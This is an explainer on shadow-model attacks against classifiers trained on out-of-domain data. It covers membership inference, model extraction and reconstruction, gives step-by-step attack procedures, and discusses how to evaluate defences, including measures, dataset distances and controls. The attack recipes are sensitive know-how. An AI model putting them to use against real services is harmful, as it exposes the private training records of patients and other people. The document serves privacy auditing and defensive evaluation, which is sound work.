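# Shadow-model attacks with out-of-domain data: how they work, when they succeed, and how to test defences against them

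## What a shadow-model attack is and what counts as a different domain

A shadow-model attack targets a machine-learning model whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains their own model, the shadow model, examines it freely, and uses what they learn to attack the target model. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input such as an image and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes (the label space). Researchers call these probabilities posteriors or confidence values.

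Attackers use shadow models for four purposes. Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in the target's training set, which is harmful when membership alone reveals something private, as with a model trained on patients who share a disease. An adversarial-example attack adds a small perturbation to an input so that the target misclassifies it. Model extraction is training a copy of the target from its responses to queries. Reconstruction is recovering a private image, either from the training set or from what a user is currently sending through the model. Researchers don't always use these names consistently. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, found "model inversion" used both for guessing a person's hidden attribute and for rebuilding a training image. He, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, reviewed 245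 publications and concluded that extraction, inversion and adversarial attacks can all benefit from a "substitute model", which is another name for a shadow model.

Attack papers usually assume that the attacker has data from the same source as the target's training data. van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025), in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, point out that this assumption is convenient for experiments but rarely holds in practice. For example, an attacker may have street photographs when the target was trained on scanned handwriting. How much this mismatch weakens the attack depends on what the attacker needs the shadow model for.

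### Why the attacker trains a model

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models for membership inference. They had in mind commercial prediction services that train a model on a customer's data and give everyone else only a query interface. Suppose an attacker submits a record and the target model returns 0.97 for the correct class. The model may have trained on that record, or the record may be easy to classify. To tell these cases apart, the attacker needs outputs for records they know were or were not in the training data. They have no such outputs from the target, but they can produce as many as they like by training a model of their own, called a shadow model.

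The original attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects data in the same format as the target's training data and distributed similarly, and splits it into a training part and a held-out part.
2. They train a shadow model on the training part, by the target's own method if they know it. Against a cloud service, they use the same service.
3. They query the shadow model with both parts and label each output "in" or "out".
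4. They train an attack model, an ordinary two-way classifier, to predict those labels from the outputs. Shokri and colleagues trained one attack model per class, because posteriors look different from class to class.
5. They query the target with the record in question and pass its posteriors and true class to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. When they attacked a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, 93.5% of the records they classified as members were in its training data.

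They also loosened the requirement on data slightly. When they replaced 10% of the features in their shadow records of users' locations with random values, that share fell from 67.8% to 66.6%. When they replaced 20%, it fell to 61.3%. For the shopping data, they generated shadow records using only the overall frequency of each feature, and the share fell from 93.5% to 79.5%. A third method searched for artificial records that the target classified with high confidence. The share was then 89.6%, but the attack found only about half of the members, and each artificial record took 156 queries on average. In all three variants, the shadow data kept the target's features and classes.

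### Imitating the target, or showing what training does to a model

The shadow models in this design serve two purposes. They imitate the target, so they should give similar outputs for similar inputs. They also show how a trained model's outputs differ between records it trained on and records it did not. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) kept only the second purpose. Their shadow model serves "only to summarize the membership status of a data point", which allowed them to train it on a different dataset.

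In extraction, the attacker's only goal is a shadow model that imitates the target. Adversarial examples also depend on imitation, because a perturbation that pushes an image across the shadow model's decision boundary helps the attacker only if it also pushes the image across the target's. In reconstruction, the attacker typically uses the shadow model to learn how to turn internal values back into images, so the two models' early layers must encode images in roughly the same way.

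Imitation is fragile under a change of domain because it depends on particular inputs. Two models that agree on street photographs may disagree on handwriting. The membership signal has a more general source. Training raises the probability of the correct class on every training record, and in a model that overfits, it does so by more than on fresh records, whether the data are digits, faces or shopping baskets. If the attacker sorts the posteriors from highest to lowest and keeps the top three, the attack's input no longer depends on which classes the model has or how many, so a rule learned on one dataset can at least be applied to another. The degree of overfitting should still matter, because a rule learned from a shadow model that overfits badly will set the wrong threshold for a target that hardly overfits.

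This division is imperfect. Many recent membership attacks judge each record by comparing the target's confidence on it with the confidence of shadow models on that same record. This comparison requires shadow models that handle the record sensibly, so it should work less well when they are trained on a different domain. Imitating the target can also make membership inference more accurate. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) call ordinary shadow models "target-agnostic" because the attacker trains them without consulting the target. The recommended number for leading attacks is 256, and one run on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, can take about six days on an A100 graphics processor. Du and colleagues instead trained a few models to match the target's outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they found over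 nine times as many members as the best earlier attack of its kind when only one non-member in 100,000 could be wrongly flagged, and used 5% of the computation. However, their attacker samples from the target's own data distribution. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) also aims to reduce the computation needed for many shadow models, by proposing a more efficient way to build them.

### How far the shadow data can lie from the target's

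"Out-of-domain" covers anything from patients at another hospital to a different kind of data entirely. Four steps are worth keeping apart.

| Shadow data | What still matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other records from the same distribution | Everything except the individual records | Two random halves of CIFAR-10 |
| Same classes, different-looking inputs | The label space | SVHN street-view digits against MNIST handwriting |
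| Different classes | The data type, sometimes the exact format | Fashion-MNIST clothing against MNIST digits |
| Different data type | Only that both models are classifiers | Newsgroup text against CIFAR-100 photographs |

Recent work on privacy auditing names two kinds of shift that fall in the middle of this scale. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses "covariate shift" when two populations share a task and a label space but differ in their inputs, and "class-support shift" when one of them lacks whole classes or subclasses. The paper compares training members with the non-members available to an auditor, but the terms apply equally well to shadow data.

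The second step covers a wide range of differences. The smallest are in the datasets of van Dartel and colleagues, which cover some 900 heart patients from four hospitals and 650 pupils from two Portuguese schools. The columns and the question stay the same, and only the people differ. USPS, a set of digits from American postcodes, is close to MNIST because both contain greyscale handwriting. The difference is larger in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), which splits the image set CINIC-10 by origin, giving the attacker the pictures from CIFAR-10 and the target those from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All the individual attacks it tests do significantly worse under that split. SVHN and MNIST differ even more.

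The shadow data can also share only some of the target's classes. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) leaves a single class out of the shadow data. A model that never trained on a class gives it a probability near zero, so comparing the target with that model on a record of that class reveals little about membership.

The scale orders datasets by what they share, but an attack does not necessarily weaken steadily as they share less. One missing class can disrupt a record-by-record comparison, yet Salem and colleagues successfully attacked a photograph classifier using newsgroup text. Input format and classes can also differ independently. For example, Fashion-MNIST has the same image format as MNIST but none of its classes, while SVHN has all of MNIST's classes in a different format. Describing the attacker's data only as "out-of-distribution" does not make clear which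 of these differences the defender tested.

### MNIST and SVHN

MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits handwritten by American census employees and high-school students. Each image is greyscale and 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Its makers scaled every digit to fit the same box and centred it, so the images differ mainly in their strokes.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house-number signs and resized to 32×32 colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Netzer, Wang and colleagues built it because software could already read handwritten digits almost perfectly but still struggled with characters in natural scenes (*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, 2011). It has 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and another 531,131 easier ones. Fonts, colours and lighting vary widely,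 many images are blurred, and Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy at 98%. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that the background sometimes contains other digits.

A classifier built for one set cannot take an image from the other without conversion. The usual conversion, as in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017), pads MNIST images to 32×32 and copies the grey channel into red, green and blue. Attack papers do not always describe this step. Shokri and colleagues, for example, simply describe MNIST images as 32×32.

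*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) reports that a classifier trained on SVHN labelled 59% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for one trained on MNIST. Guessing would give about 10%. Going from MNIST to SVHN is harder, because SVHN is more varied and a model trained on it generalises better. An attacker who holds SVHN and targets an MNIST model is therefore better placed than one in the opposite position, and results in one direction can't be assumed to hold in the other.

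The 59% can vary too. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports 82.4% for the same direction, also without any adaptation to MNIST, after normalising each image separately. In the harder direction, *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* randomly inverted MNIST images and shifted their brightness during training, which raised accuracy from 37% to nearly that of a classifier trained on SVHN. The method also used unlabelled SVHN images, which an attacker may lack. Still, a good part of the gap between these datasets seems to lie in contrast and colour, which attackers can easily alter in their own data.

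Membership inference can also fail on MNIST when the shadow data is in-domain. Only 51.7% of the records that Shokri and colleagues' attack labelled as members were in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attributed this to the small number of classes and the lack of randomness within each class. If an attack with SVHN shadow data fails against an MNIST model, the domain mismatch may therefore not be the cause, and only an in-domain attack on the same target can show whether it is.

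### What the attacker can see

If the target model returns posteriors, the attacker receives the probability of every class, or of the top few. This assumption is realistic, because the Amazon and Alibaba image-recognition services that He and colleagues surveyed returned confidence scores with their labels. Amazon charged 1,300 dollars per million queries.

Membership inference is weaker, but still possible, when the target returns only the label of its top-ranked class. When Shokri and colleagues limited their shopping model's output to the label, attack accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, and on hospital records it fell from 83% to 73%. The attack can still work because the target makes different mistakes on members and non-members.

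Intermediate values are the numbers that pass between the layers of a network. Split inference exposes them because the first layers run on the user's device and the rest run on a server. Whoever controls the server receives the output of the first layers, which is the starting point for reconstruction attacks.

An attacker who cannot query the target must develop the attack entirely on the shadow model and rely on it transferring to the target. This can work for adversarial examples, but membership inference needs at least one query per record, and extraction usually needs thousands. Knowledge of the target's architecture is separate from the kind of access the attacker has, so a test should state both.

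### How to read the measures

Researchers score the four kinds of attack differently. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, and SSIM is the structural similarity index.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of records declared members that are members | 80 members among 100 declared: 0.80 |
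| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of all members that the attack finds | 150 of 200 members found: 0.75 |
| AUC | Chance that a random member scores above a random non-member | Member scores higher in 80 of 100 pairs: 0.80 |
| True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate | Recall under a threshold that almost no non-member passes | 300 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members pass: 3% at 0.1% |
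| Fooling rate | Share of perturbed inputs that the target misclassifies | 620 of 1,000 inputs: 62% |
| Copy accuracy | Share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly | 9,100 of 10,000 inputs: 91% |
| Agreement | Share of inputs on which copy and target give the same class, right or wrong | 9,000 of 10,000 inputs: 90% |
| PSNR | 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared pixel error), in decibels | Pixels from 0 to 1, error 0.01: 20 dB |
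| SSIM | Likeness in local brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical | Equal brightness and contrast, correlation 0.6: about 0.6 |

Precision and recall can make an attack look better than it is. Against the location data, Shokri and colleagues reached a precision of 0.678 and a recall of 0.98 on equal numbers of members and non-members, which implies that the attack also labelled about 47% of the non-members as members. If only one record in a hundred were a member, the same attack would have a precision of about 2%. This is why newer work reports the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. AUC doesn't replace this measure because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no attacker would use. Measuring such low false-positive rates requires many non-members. At the 0.001% that Du and colleagues use, a test needs 100,000 non-member scores to allow even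 one false positive.

A fooling rate means little without the target's error rate on clean inputs. If the target misclassifies 5% of them, a fooling rate of 8% indicates a weak attack. Some papers count only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, while others count every change of class. The two rates can differ noticeably when the target is inaccurate.

A copy can agree with the target more often than it is correct when it reproduces the target's mistakes. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about accuracy, while someone who plans to use the copy to build adversarial examples cares more about agreement.

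PSNR and SSIM compare a reconstruction with the original at matching positions. A legible digit shifted by two pixels can score badly on both, so a low score alone does not show that the image stayed private.

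## Specifying the attacker's data and measuring its distance from the target's

Researchers evaluating an attack with out-of-domain shadow data should first record the sources of the target's training data, the attacker's shadow data, and the non-members in the test set. Papers often omit the third. This does no harm in the usual experiment, where researchers split one dataset at random and all three sets share a distribution. When the sources differ, the choice of non-members can make an attack look useless or nearly perfect.

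Each entry should give the source, the classes, the format and any conversion. A test against a digit classifier might list MNIST training images, SVHN images converted to 28×28 greyscale, and MNIST test images. The evaluator should also state how the attacker uses the shadow data, because this varies. In *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024), an attacker with text from another domain uses it to train a shadow model for membership inference. For extraction, the attacker instead sends the text unlabelled to the target and collects the answers. The attacks other than membership inference have no non-members, so their third entry is the set of inputs used to score them, such as the images to perturb or reconstruct.

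### Two tests on the same hospital data

van Dartel and colleagues trained a target model on the patients of one hospital and gave the attacker those of another, for example Long Beach and Switzerland. The attack came from research on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Half of the test records were members and half were non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

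In their first design, the non-members were patients from the target's own hospital whom the researchers had kept out of training. The attack classified 47.75% of the records correctly, and 50.30% in the same test on pupils from two Portuguese schools.

This was surprising because Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, had attacked models trained on the same two datasets with far more success. van Dartel and colleagues put the earlier accuracy at up to 90%. The main difference was in the non-members. Humphries and colleagues had trained on one hospital and taken every non-member from the other three. When van Dartel and colleagues also drew their non-members from a third distribution, the accuracy of their own attack rose to 91.23%. They tried three mixtures as well:

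| Share of non-members from a third distribution | Attack accuracy on the Heart data |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.75% |
| 25% | 60.71% |
| 50% | 57.78% |
| 75% | 70.24% |
| 100% | 91.23% |

The two ends of this table measure different abilities. Suppose a target model was trained on MNIST and the evaluator took all the non-members from SVHN. A rule that labels every handwritten digit a member would score 100%. The rule would also mislabel every handwritten digit that the model never trained on, but this test contains none and so can't reveal the error. With non-members from MNIST, the same rule would score 50%. Likewise, an attack can score well in the second design of van Dartel and colleagues by recognising which hospital a patient comes from, and they suggest calling this "distribution membership" inference.

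The intermediate results only partly fit the paper's summary that accuracy rises with the share of outside non-members. If the attack kept the same rule throughout, accuracy would rise in a straight line, to about 59%, 69% and 80% for the three mixtures. Two of the measured values are 10 to 12 points below that line, and accuracy falls as the share rises from 25% to 50%. The four hospitals have only 123 to 303 patients each, so chance probably explains much of this. The gap between 47.75% and 91.23% is too wide to attribute to chance.

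The 47.75% is also weaker evidence than it looks that mismatched shadow data defeats the attack, because the attack barely worked on the Heart data even without the mismatch. When van Dartel and colleagues split that data at random, so that the attacker had in-domain data, accuracy was only 51.56%. Accuracy fell further on the pupils' data, from 57.11% with a random split to 50.30% with mismatched data, but that attack was weak to begin with.

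The two teams also ran different attacks. Humphries and colleagues had too few hospital and school records left over to train shadow models, so on these datasets they used a threshold attack, which labels a record a member if the target's loss on it is low. Loss is the training penalty, which grows as the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Both attacks did well when the non-members came from elsewhere, which supports van Dartel and colleagues' explanation that the non-members caused the conflict.

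Humphries and colleagues can reasonably defend their design, because hospitals do train models on their own patients, and the person an attacker is curious about may have been treated elsewhere. If a model was trained on nearly every patient at one hospital, evidence that a record fits that hospital is close to evidence of membership. The appropriate design depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows where the patient was treated, recognising the hospital reveals nothing new, so the test needs non-members from the same hospital. An evaluator who can't tell which attacker to expect should run both tests and report the results separately.

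Non-members from a different distribution can also make an attack look weaker. In one experiment with US census records, Humphries and colleagues trained a model only on men's records to predict high incomes, and used equal numbers of men and women as non-members. The model was more accurate on the non-members, apparently because women's income category was easier to predict. The threshold attack therefore labelled many non-members as members, and its true-positive rate fell below its false-positive rate. Subtle differences in origin can also affect the results. Attacks did considerably better when members and non-members came from two extracts of the 1994 census prepared by different researchers than after the team had shuffled the extracts together.

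### Checking the test set without the model

An evaluator can detect this problem by trying to separate members from non-members without using the target model. If a simple classifier can tell them apart using only the records, an attack can score well without detecting anything about training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied this check to eight published test sets, and the classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight.

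*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a version for images to a benchmark for models that process both images and text. The benchmark contained 300 photographs from the training data (members) and 300 collected after training (non-members). The team converted each photograph into a list of numbers with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trained a logistic regression to separate the two groups. The regression reached an AUC of 0.949 without querying the models, while the attack published with the benchmark, which queried them, had reached at most 0.82.

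Miyamoto and colleagues then built a benchmark of 6,000 images whose members and non-members came from similar sources and periods. The same check gave AUCs of 0.515 to 0.583, and ten attack variants scored between 0.407 and 0.527, which is about chance. They also trained a new target model, so the new test set may not explain the whole drop. *FiMMIA* (2025) used simpler features, such as histograms of local texture, and found severe shifts in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined.

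In an out-of-domain evaluation, this check should compare only members with non-members, because the shadow data is meant to be easy for a classifier to tell from the target's data. If no suitable non-members exist, better statistics cannot fix the test. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (2024) argues that nobody can establish an attack's false positive rate without sampling records that could have been in the training set but were not.

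### Measuring the distance with Gaussians

"Another hospital" and "street-view digits" describe a mismatch without saying how large it is. van Dartel and colleagues proposed a number for tables of records. Their measure works as follows:

1. Take one class, such as patients with heart disease, and compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Do this separately for the target's data and the attacker's.
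2. Treat each of the two groups as a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) with that mean and covariance.
3. Compute the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the first distribution into the second.
4. Repeat for the other classes and average the results.

The Gaussians are there for convenience. The exact distance between two arbitrary distributions is very expensive to compute when there are many features, but for Gaussians there is a formula. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, it is

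W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2 (C₁^½ C₂ C₁^½)^½ )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second how much the spreads and correlations differ. For K classes, the final measure is D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K, where d₁ is the distance W₂ for the first class, and so on. Because the calculation handles classes one at a time, D ignores differences in how common each class is. A hospital with more sick patients does not count as distant if its sick and healthy patients resemble those elsewhere.

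With a single feature, the formula reduces to W₂ = √((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Pixel brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) makes a simple example. *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) lists the usual values, computed over all pixels: a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 for MNIST, and 0.4438 and 0.2010 for the green channel of SVHN. Ignoring the classes, the distance is

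W₂ = √((0.1307 − 0.4438)² + (0.3081 − 0.2010)²) = √(0.0980 + 0.0115) ≈ 0.33

Most of this comes from the means, since MNIST images are mostly black background. The full measure would repeat the calculation for each digit, with every pixel as a feature.

The example also shows that this distance can be zero for two very different datasets. An attacker can make it zero by rescaling the SVHN pixels to MNIST's mean of 0.1307 and standard deviation of 0.3081, but the images are still photographs of house numbers. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) attributes the large gap between the two datasets to clutter and blur, and average brightness captures hardly any of either. The Gaussian is also a poor fit, because with MNIST's mean and standard deviation it places about a third of its probability below zero, and pixel values cannot be negative.

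The full measure is also unreliable on small samples. On randomly split data the true distance is zero, but van Dartel and colleagues measured 197 for the pupils, compared with 21,900 when they split by school. They attribute the 197 to errors in estimating the means and covariances, and expect it to shrink with more data. On the Heart data they report 1.14 × 10¹⁰ for the random split and 1.84 × 10⁴¹ for the split by hospital. These values can't reflect real differences between patients, because the distance can't be much larger than the features themselves, and features such as age and cholesterol run to the hundreds at most. A likely cause is numerical error in the matrix square root, which is unstable when a covariance matrix is nearly singular. At best, the Heart values show which split is more uneven.

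The estimation is even harder for images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so each digit's covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct entries, which must be estimated from about 6,000 images. Van Dartel and colleagues themselves consider the measure better suited to tabular data, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and recommend developing a separate measure for images.

### Distances for images

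A common solution is to compare images by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. The Fréchet distance, usually used to judge generated images, applies the Gaussian formula above to these features, normally without separating classes. Miyamoto and colleagues computed it alongside their classifier check and found it less sensitive. For a test set that paired real photographs with AI-generated non-members, the Fréchet distance was 0.157, barely above the 0.152 for one of their own matched sets. The classifier's AUC was 0.729 for the set with AI-generated images and 0.583 for the matched set. AUC is also easier to interpret, because 0.5 always means that the classifier found no difference.

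Neither method compares labels. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) introduced OTDD, a distance that does. It matches the labelled images of one dataset with those of another so that the total distance between matched pairs is as small as possible. The distance between a pair depends on how different the images and their classes are, where the difference between two classes is the distance between the sets of images with those labels. OTDD works even if the datasets have no classes in common, so it can compare MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, for which the class-by-class average of van Dartel and colleagues is undefined. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) introduced a faster approximation.

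OTDD can be counterintuitive. MNIST and USPS both contain handwritten digits, but they were not the closest pair among the five datasets in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*. The zeros in USPS were remarkably far from every MNIST digit, and estimates based on small samples of USPS varied widely. Whichever distance an evaluator uses, they should therefore also compute it between two random halves of the target's data, to see how large it is when there is no mismatch.

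### Does distance predict whether an attack works?

There is good evidence that OTDD predicts a related outcome, how well a model trained on one dataset adapts to another. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* found a strong correlation on MNIST and similar datasets. There are exceptions. In *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023), all the source datasets helped about equally in classifying USPS digits, whatever their distance. A model with five labelled examples per class was already almost 81% accurate, which left little room for a better source to improve accuracy.

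The evidence is thinner for shadow-model attacks, because most studies compare one matched dataset with one mismatched dataset and don't measure the distance. Data from a different source can weaken the attack a lot or very little. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) found that a mismatch lowered attack performance in most cases. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on pictures from ImageNet, and the attack identified noticeably fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But *Membership-Doctor* (2022) trained shadow models on images collected from the internet for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and still attacked a CIFAR-100 model with over 95% accuracy.

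Even a perfect measure of the distance between datasets would leave out how much the target overfits and what the attacker wants to do. The studies also cover a limited range of mismatches. According to *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, no earlier work on shifted shadow data had tested an attacker who lacked some of the target's classes. For now, a distance helps describe a test and compare it with others, but you still have to run the attack to find out whether it works.

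### Working out the target's domain from the model

So far, the evaluator has assigned the attacker's data. Real attackers can choose their own if they know roughly what the target does. Gu and Chen (2023), in *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack*, asked whether an attacker could learn this from the model itself. Their attacker knows only the size of the input images and the number of classes, and sees the probabilities the model returns. The attacker also has candidate datasets and wants to rank them by similarity to the target's training data.

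The method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates images and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. For each candidate dataset, the attacker does the following:

1. Train a GAN to produce images like those in the candidate dataset, and keep a copy.
2. Continue training the copy with an additional goal: the target model should assign its images to some class with high confidence.
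3. Generate one set of images with the original GAN and another with the altered copy, and measure the OTDD between them.

If the candidate resembles the target's training data, the target is already fairly confident about the generated images, so the extra goal changes them less than it would if the candidate were unrelated. The smallest change therefore indicates the most similar candidate.

Gu and Chen tested this on eight datasets of digits, letters, clothing, faces and photographs. They converted the images to greyscale at a single size and used seven classes from each dataset. They then treated each dataset in turn as the hidden one and ranked the others as candidates. The rankings were close to the true OTDD rankings for MNIST and EMNIST, an extended set of handwritten characters. They were worse for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because the GANs produced poor images of those datasets.

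When Gu and Chen later used candidate datasets to help reconstruct training images, the top-ranked dataset helped more than the second, and the second more than the third. Using the best candidate instead of none raised the target model's accuracy in classifying the reconstructed images by up to about 30 percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that similarity predicts attack success, but it comes from a reconstruction attack, and the accuracy doesn't measure how closely the reconstructed images resembled real ones.

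The experiment made the attack easier in two ways. Several hidden datasets had a close relative among the candidates, as CIFAR-10 has in CIFAR-100. A GAN also normally learns from gradients, which show how to change an image to raise the target's confidence, and an ordinary query interface doesn't return them. The attack therefore suits a stolen model file better than an online service. The follow-up attack in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy* (Gu, He and Chen, 2023) arranges the contents of many datasets into a tree of concepts and gradually adjusts its estimate of which ones the training data contained. It needed fewer queries to the target than the alternatives and worked on a model presented as a function with no name or description.

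A defender should therefore not count on the domain staying secret. It is rarely secret, since a service that reads handwritten forms has to tell its customers what it does. But an attacker who knows the domain may still lack data from it. For example, they may correctly conclude that a model classifies scans of a rare disease and have no way to obtain such scans. An evaluation can reasonably assume that in-domain data is scarce, but it should let the attacker choose the best substitute available.

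### Controls

A result with out-of-domain shadow data is hard to interpret on its own. The most important comparison is with the same attack using in-domain shadow data, because without it a failure can't be attributed to the mismatch. The in-domain result is only an approximate upper bound, since another dataset may occasionally do better by chance or because it is larger. For a fair comparison, both attacks should use the same number of shadow records, architecture and training method.

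The evaluator also needs to know what the attacker could achieve without a shadow model. If an attack only matches this baseline, the shadow data gave the attacker no advantage.

| Attack | Baseline without a shadow model |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Rank records by the target's confidence in the correct class and compute the AUC |
| Adversarial examples | Add random noise of the same size as the perturbation |
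| Model extraction | Train on the labelled data the attacker already has, without the target's answers |
| Reconstruction | Submit the average image of the shadow data |

For membership inference, the model-free check of the test set should accompany this baseline. Humphries and colleagues used another control, which suits cases where members and non-members must come from different sources. They pooled the two groups, drew new members and non-members at random, retrained the target and repeated the attack. Comparing the two results shows how much of the attack's success depends on the difference in origin.

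One out-of-domain dataset is not enough, because it may happen to suit the target unusually well or badly. Against an MNIST model, an evaluator could use USPS, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and a non-image dataset, and report every result, not just the strongest. Varying one property at a time also helps. For example, converting SVHN to greyscale and matching its brightness to MNIST's shows how much of the attack's loss of performance remains after these easy corrections.

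A single run can mislead even when the average accuracy is stable. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* repeated several attacks on the same target with different random seeds and in-domain shadow data. For each pair of runs, it divided the number of members that both found by the number that at least one found. This ratio averaged below 0.4 at a false-positive rate of 10%, so two runs of the same attack often identified largely different members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, several runs of the strongest attacks together found about five times as many members as one run, although pooling runs also adds false positives. Most of the variation came from how the attacker divided and shuffled the shadow data, while the networks' starting weights had little effect. Repeated runs should therefore use a new split each time. The paper used six runs because its measures had mostly begun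 to settle by then.

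## Inferring training membership with a shadow model from another domain

Unrelated shadow data has looked most promising for membership inference. Salem and colleagues reported in *ML-Leaks*, first posted in 2018, that a shadow model trained on faces or newsgroup posts let them attack a photograph classifier about as well as one trained on similar photographs. If this held generally, defenders could not rely on attackers lacking suitable data. However, the photograph classifier overfitted far more than any model a company would deploy, and later work suggests that this explains much of the attack's success.

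### The data transferring attack

Salem and colleagues call their method the "data transferring attack". The attacker needs posteriors from the target and a labelled dataset of any kind, and does the following:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train one shadow model on the first half.
3. Query the shadow model with every record from both halves. For each record, sort the posteriors from highest to lowest and keep the first three (or both, if there are only two classes).
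4. Label these numbers "member" if the record comes from the first half and "non-member" if it comes from the second.
5. Train a small classifier, the attack model, to predict the label from the numbers.
6. Query the target with the record in question, sort and shorten its posteriors in the same way, and pass them to the attack model.

This attack requires training far fewer models than the original attack of Shokri and colleagues, with little loss of accuracy. When Salem and colleagues used in-domain shadow data against a CIFAR-100 model, one shadow model and one attack model achieved a precision and recall of 0.95. The original design, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, achieved a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94.

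Sorting the posteriors removes the identity of the classes. Unsorted posteriors have a fixed position for each class, so an attack model trained on a clothing classifier's output might learn something about the position for dresses. That would be meaningless for a digit classifier, where the same position could stand for the digit 3. After sorting, the first number is always the highest posterior, whichever class it belongs to. Keeping only three numbers gives the attack model inputs of the same length, whether the classifier has 20 classes or 100.

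Sorting the posteriors and keeping only the top three doesn't seem to discard much useful information. On CIFAR-100 with in-domain shadow data, *Membership-Doctor* reported attack accuracy of 95.3% with unsorted posteriors, 97.5% with all posteriors sorted, and 97.4% with only the top three.

The shadow model also never has to process the target's records. An attacker with colour photographs can therefore attack a model that accepts only small greyscale images, without converting any images. Attacks that compare the target and shadow models on the same record lack this advantage.

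Sorted posteriors still depend partly on the label space. The highest posterior is at least 0.5 in a two-class model but can be as low as 0.01 in a 100-class model, so the same value can indicate different degrees of uncertainty. Sorting also hides whether the prediction was correct. Suppose the target classifies a handwritten 4 as a 9 with probability 0.97. The image is probably not a training record, because training would have raised the probability of "4", but its sorted posteriors look like those of a correctly classified training image. An attacker who knows the true class can add a yes-or-no value for whether the prediction was correct, which works for any set of classes. The strongest attack overall in *Membership-Doctor* used such a value, together with unsorted posteriors.

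### An SVHN shadow model against an MNIST target

No published membership experiment appears to use SVHN shadow data against an MNIST target. Salem and colleagues used MNIST but not SVHN. *Why Train More?* (2023) lists both among its membership inference datasets, but as separate benchmarks. The posteriors in the following example are therefore invented.

The attacker divides SVHN's training images into two halves and trains a shadow model on one of them. The model is more confident on the images it trained on:

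| Image given to the shadow model | Three largest posteriors (illustrative) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| House-number 7, training half | 0.99, 0.005, 0.002 | Member |
| House-number 2, training half | 0.97, 0.02, 0.005 | Member |
| House-number 7, held-out half | 0.81, 0.12, 0.03 | Non-member |
| House-number 5, held-out half | 0.64, 0.22, 0.07 | Non-member |

From thousands of such rows, the attack model might learn a rule close to "member if the highest posterior is above 0.9". The attacker then applies this rule to an MNIST model. The result depends heavily on how that model was trained. The next table compares a target that memorised a few hundred digits with one trained on the full MNIST training set that generalises well.

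| Image given to the target | Overfitted target (illustrative) | Well-generalising target (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4, member | 0.99, 0.006, 0.002 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.0005 |
| Handwritten 4, non-member | 0.78, 0.15, 0.04 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0004 |
| What the rule answers | Member, non-member | Member, member |

The rule works on the overfitted target even though it came from street photographs. On the other target, it labels nearly every digit a member and is right about half the time.

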